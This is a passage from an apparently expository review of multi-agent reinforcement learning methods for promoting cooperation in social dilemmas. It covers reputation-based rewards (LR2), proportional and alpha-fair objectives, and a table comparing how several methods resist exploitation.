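Reputation could tell an agent whom to trust before it has had a bad experience of its own. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to rate their neighbours, using a method called LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward). They placed 400 agents on a square grid, each playing a two-player dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent learns one policy for playing and another for rating. Its reputation, P, is a running average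 of its neighbours' ratings from 0 to 1, and its training reward is

game reward × (β + (1 − β) × P)

With β = 1, reputation has no effect on reward. If β is set to 0.5 for illustration, an agent with a reputation of 0 trains on half its game reward. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 1.3 while its partner gets −0.3. An agent with four cooperating partners then gets 4 by cooperating and 5.2 by defecting. If cooperators have a reputation of 0.75 and defectors 0.1, the training rewards become 3.5 for cooperating and 2.86 for defecting, so cooperating is better.

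A cooperator surrounded by defectors earns −1.2, and a good reputation makes more of that loss count. The cooperator would earn 0 by defecting, whatever its reputation. This may help explain why cooperation in Ren and colleagues' experiments declined at first, survived in clusters and then spread from them.

The next table gives the share of agents cooperating after training in two Prisoner's Dilemmas.

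| Training | Defector gets 1.1, cooperator −0.1 | Defector gets 1.3, cooperator −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0% | 0% |
| Agents see reputations, but their reward ignores them | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

When the temptation to defect was small, agents trained on their own reward cooperated if they could see reputations. When it was larger, they cooperated only if their reward was changed. Even with LR2, cooperation declined as the defector's reward rose from 1.30 to 1.37, with the lone cooperator's reward at about −0.33. Ren and colleagues suggest that agents had more trouble identifying cooperators.

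All 400 agents in each population trained in the same way, so the results don't show what a selfish newcomer would earn. A newcomer that trained only on its game reward would not be affected by the reputation formula and would still prefer a reward of 5.2 to one of 4. Its neighbours could see its poor reputation and defect, but an LR2 agent makes the same choice towards all four of its own neighbours, so it would have to punish up to three cooperators along with the defector, much like a contributor who withdraws from the public goods game.

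### Fairness objectives

Two papers from 2026 replace the team reward with objectives that give more weight to agents who earn little. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use proportional fairness, which adds up the logarithms of agents' returns. Each agent maximises

log(own return) + w × (sum of the logarithms of the others' returns)

where w is its level of altruism. Doubling a return adds the same amount to its logarithm whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100, so an extra apple counts for more when it goes to a poorer agent.

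In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Xu and colleagues show that mutual cooperation becomes stable when

w ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

Here T is the reward for defecting against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation and S the reward for cooperating against a defector. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the next table adds 1 to every reward in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. The table compares this objective with an ordinary weighted sum, which is the agent's own reward plus w times its partner's.

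| Objective | Cooperating with a cooperator is better if | Cooperating with a defector is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | w is above 0.67 | w is above 0.25 |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | w is above 0.29 | w is above 0.63 |

With w between 0.29 and 0.63, an agent using logarithms does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. No value of w gives the weighted sum this property. Proportional fairness can therefore encourage conditional cooperation, although two agents that expect each other to defect will still defect. The effect also depends on the constant added to every reward. If the table had added 10 instead of 1, no value of w would produce it.

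Xu and colleagues tested their method with seven agents in the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up. With w = 1, groups collected about 120 apples per 100-step episode, compared with about 40 for groups maximising the plain sum of rewards. In the plain-sum groups, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. With proportional fairness, all seven agents harvested similar amounts.

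Groups did better still with w = 0.7, and their harvest fell when w was as low as 0.2. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, agents with w = 0.7 or w = 1 would keep cooperating with a defector. The thresholds in Clean Up may be quite different, but a setting that works well in a uniform group doesn't necessarily resist exploitation.

The comparison has other limits. Training lasted 300,000 steps, a tiny fraction of what Willis and colleagues used in their search for the self-interest level, so the plain-sum groups may have needed longer to learn. Xu and colleagues note that seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples in this setup.

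The same team generalised the objective in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). All agents now share one objective, and a parameter α controls how strongly it favours the poor. An agent's gains count in proportion to

1 / (its expected return + a small constant)^α

Suppose one agent expects 100 apples and another 25, and ignore the constant. With α = 0, as under a team reward, an extra apple counts the same whichever agent gets it. With α = 1, which gives proportional fairness, it counts four times as much if it goes to the poorer agent. With α = 1.5, it counts eight times as much. As α grows without limit, only the poorest agent matters.

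In Harvest, α-fair groups collected slightly more apples than groups trained with the corresponding team-reward methods and shared them more evenly. In Clean Up, they collected only minimally more, and the earlier proportional-fairness method seemed to do better. When α was above 1, training depended heavily on the agents that were learning worst, which made it unstable.

The second paper also proves that an idealised version of its algorithm never lowers the shared objective with any update, and that any policies it converges to are a Nash equilibrium for agents that share this objective. A selfish agent has a different objective, so the proof does not rule out exploitation by one.

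Both papers report results for groups in which every agent trained on the fair objective, with no selfish co-players. A fair objective would give less weight to a rich free-rider's apples, but the other agents would still have a reason to clean the river for one another, and the free-rider would benefit too. The methods also need positive rewards, so they can't be used in versions of the games where agents fine one another. Envious agents in Harvest relied on those fines to restrain selfish ones.

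### How the methods compare

An empty cell means no test was reported. The recovery entry for approximate Markov tit-for-tat describes how the method is meant to work, not a measured result.

| Method | Cooperation among themselves | Losses to defectors or exploiters | Recovery after defection or error | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | Maintained | Resisted defecting partners in two-player games | Returns to cooperation after k steps | Cooperative and defecting policies for the game, and the partner's actions |
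| Reciprocators | Close to full in the Prisoner's Dilemma and high in Coins | Small loss to M-FOS | Returned to cooperation with a naive learner, in repeated cycles | The full state of the game, and everyone's actions and rewards |
| Advantage Alignment | High in six of eight runs | Small, including against trained exploiters | Good in two games, poor in Split No-Comm | Both agents' rewards in training, and past rounds during play |
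| LR2 | 98–100% in two Prisoner's Dilemmas | | | Neighbours' actions and ratings |
| Proportional fairness | High and fairly equal harvest in Clean Up | | | Estimates of every agent's return, and positive rewards |
| α-fairness | Slightly larger and more equal harvest in Harvest, little gain in Clean Up | | | Estimates of every agent's return, positive rewards and the full state |

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, Reciprocators and Advantage Alignment all resisted exploitation in experiments, but those experiments used two-player games, where withdrawing cooperation affects only the partner that defected. The methods tested in Clean Up and Harvest faced no selfish co-players.

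Relying on information about co-players could also be a weakness. Reciprocators must observe their co-players' rewards to estimate their own influence, so a co-player that could hide or misreport its rewards might avoid punishment, as with the payment schemes that relied on agents' own reports. Advantage Alignment uses the opponent's rewards only in training. During play, its agents respond to their partner's actions in earlier rounds, but in Clean Up they might not see who cleaned.
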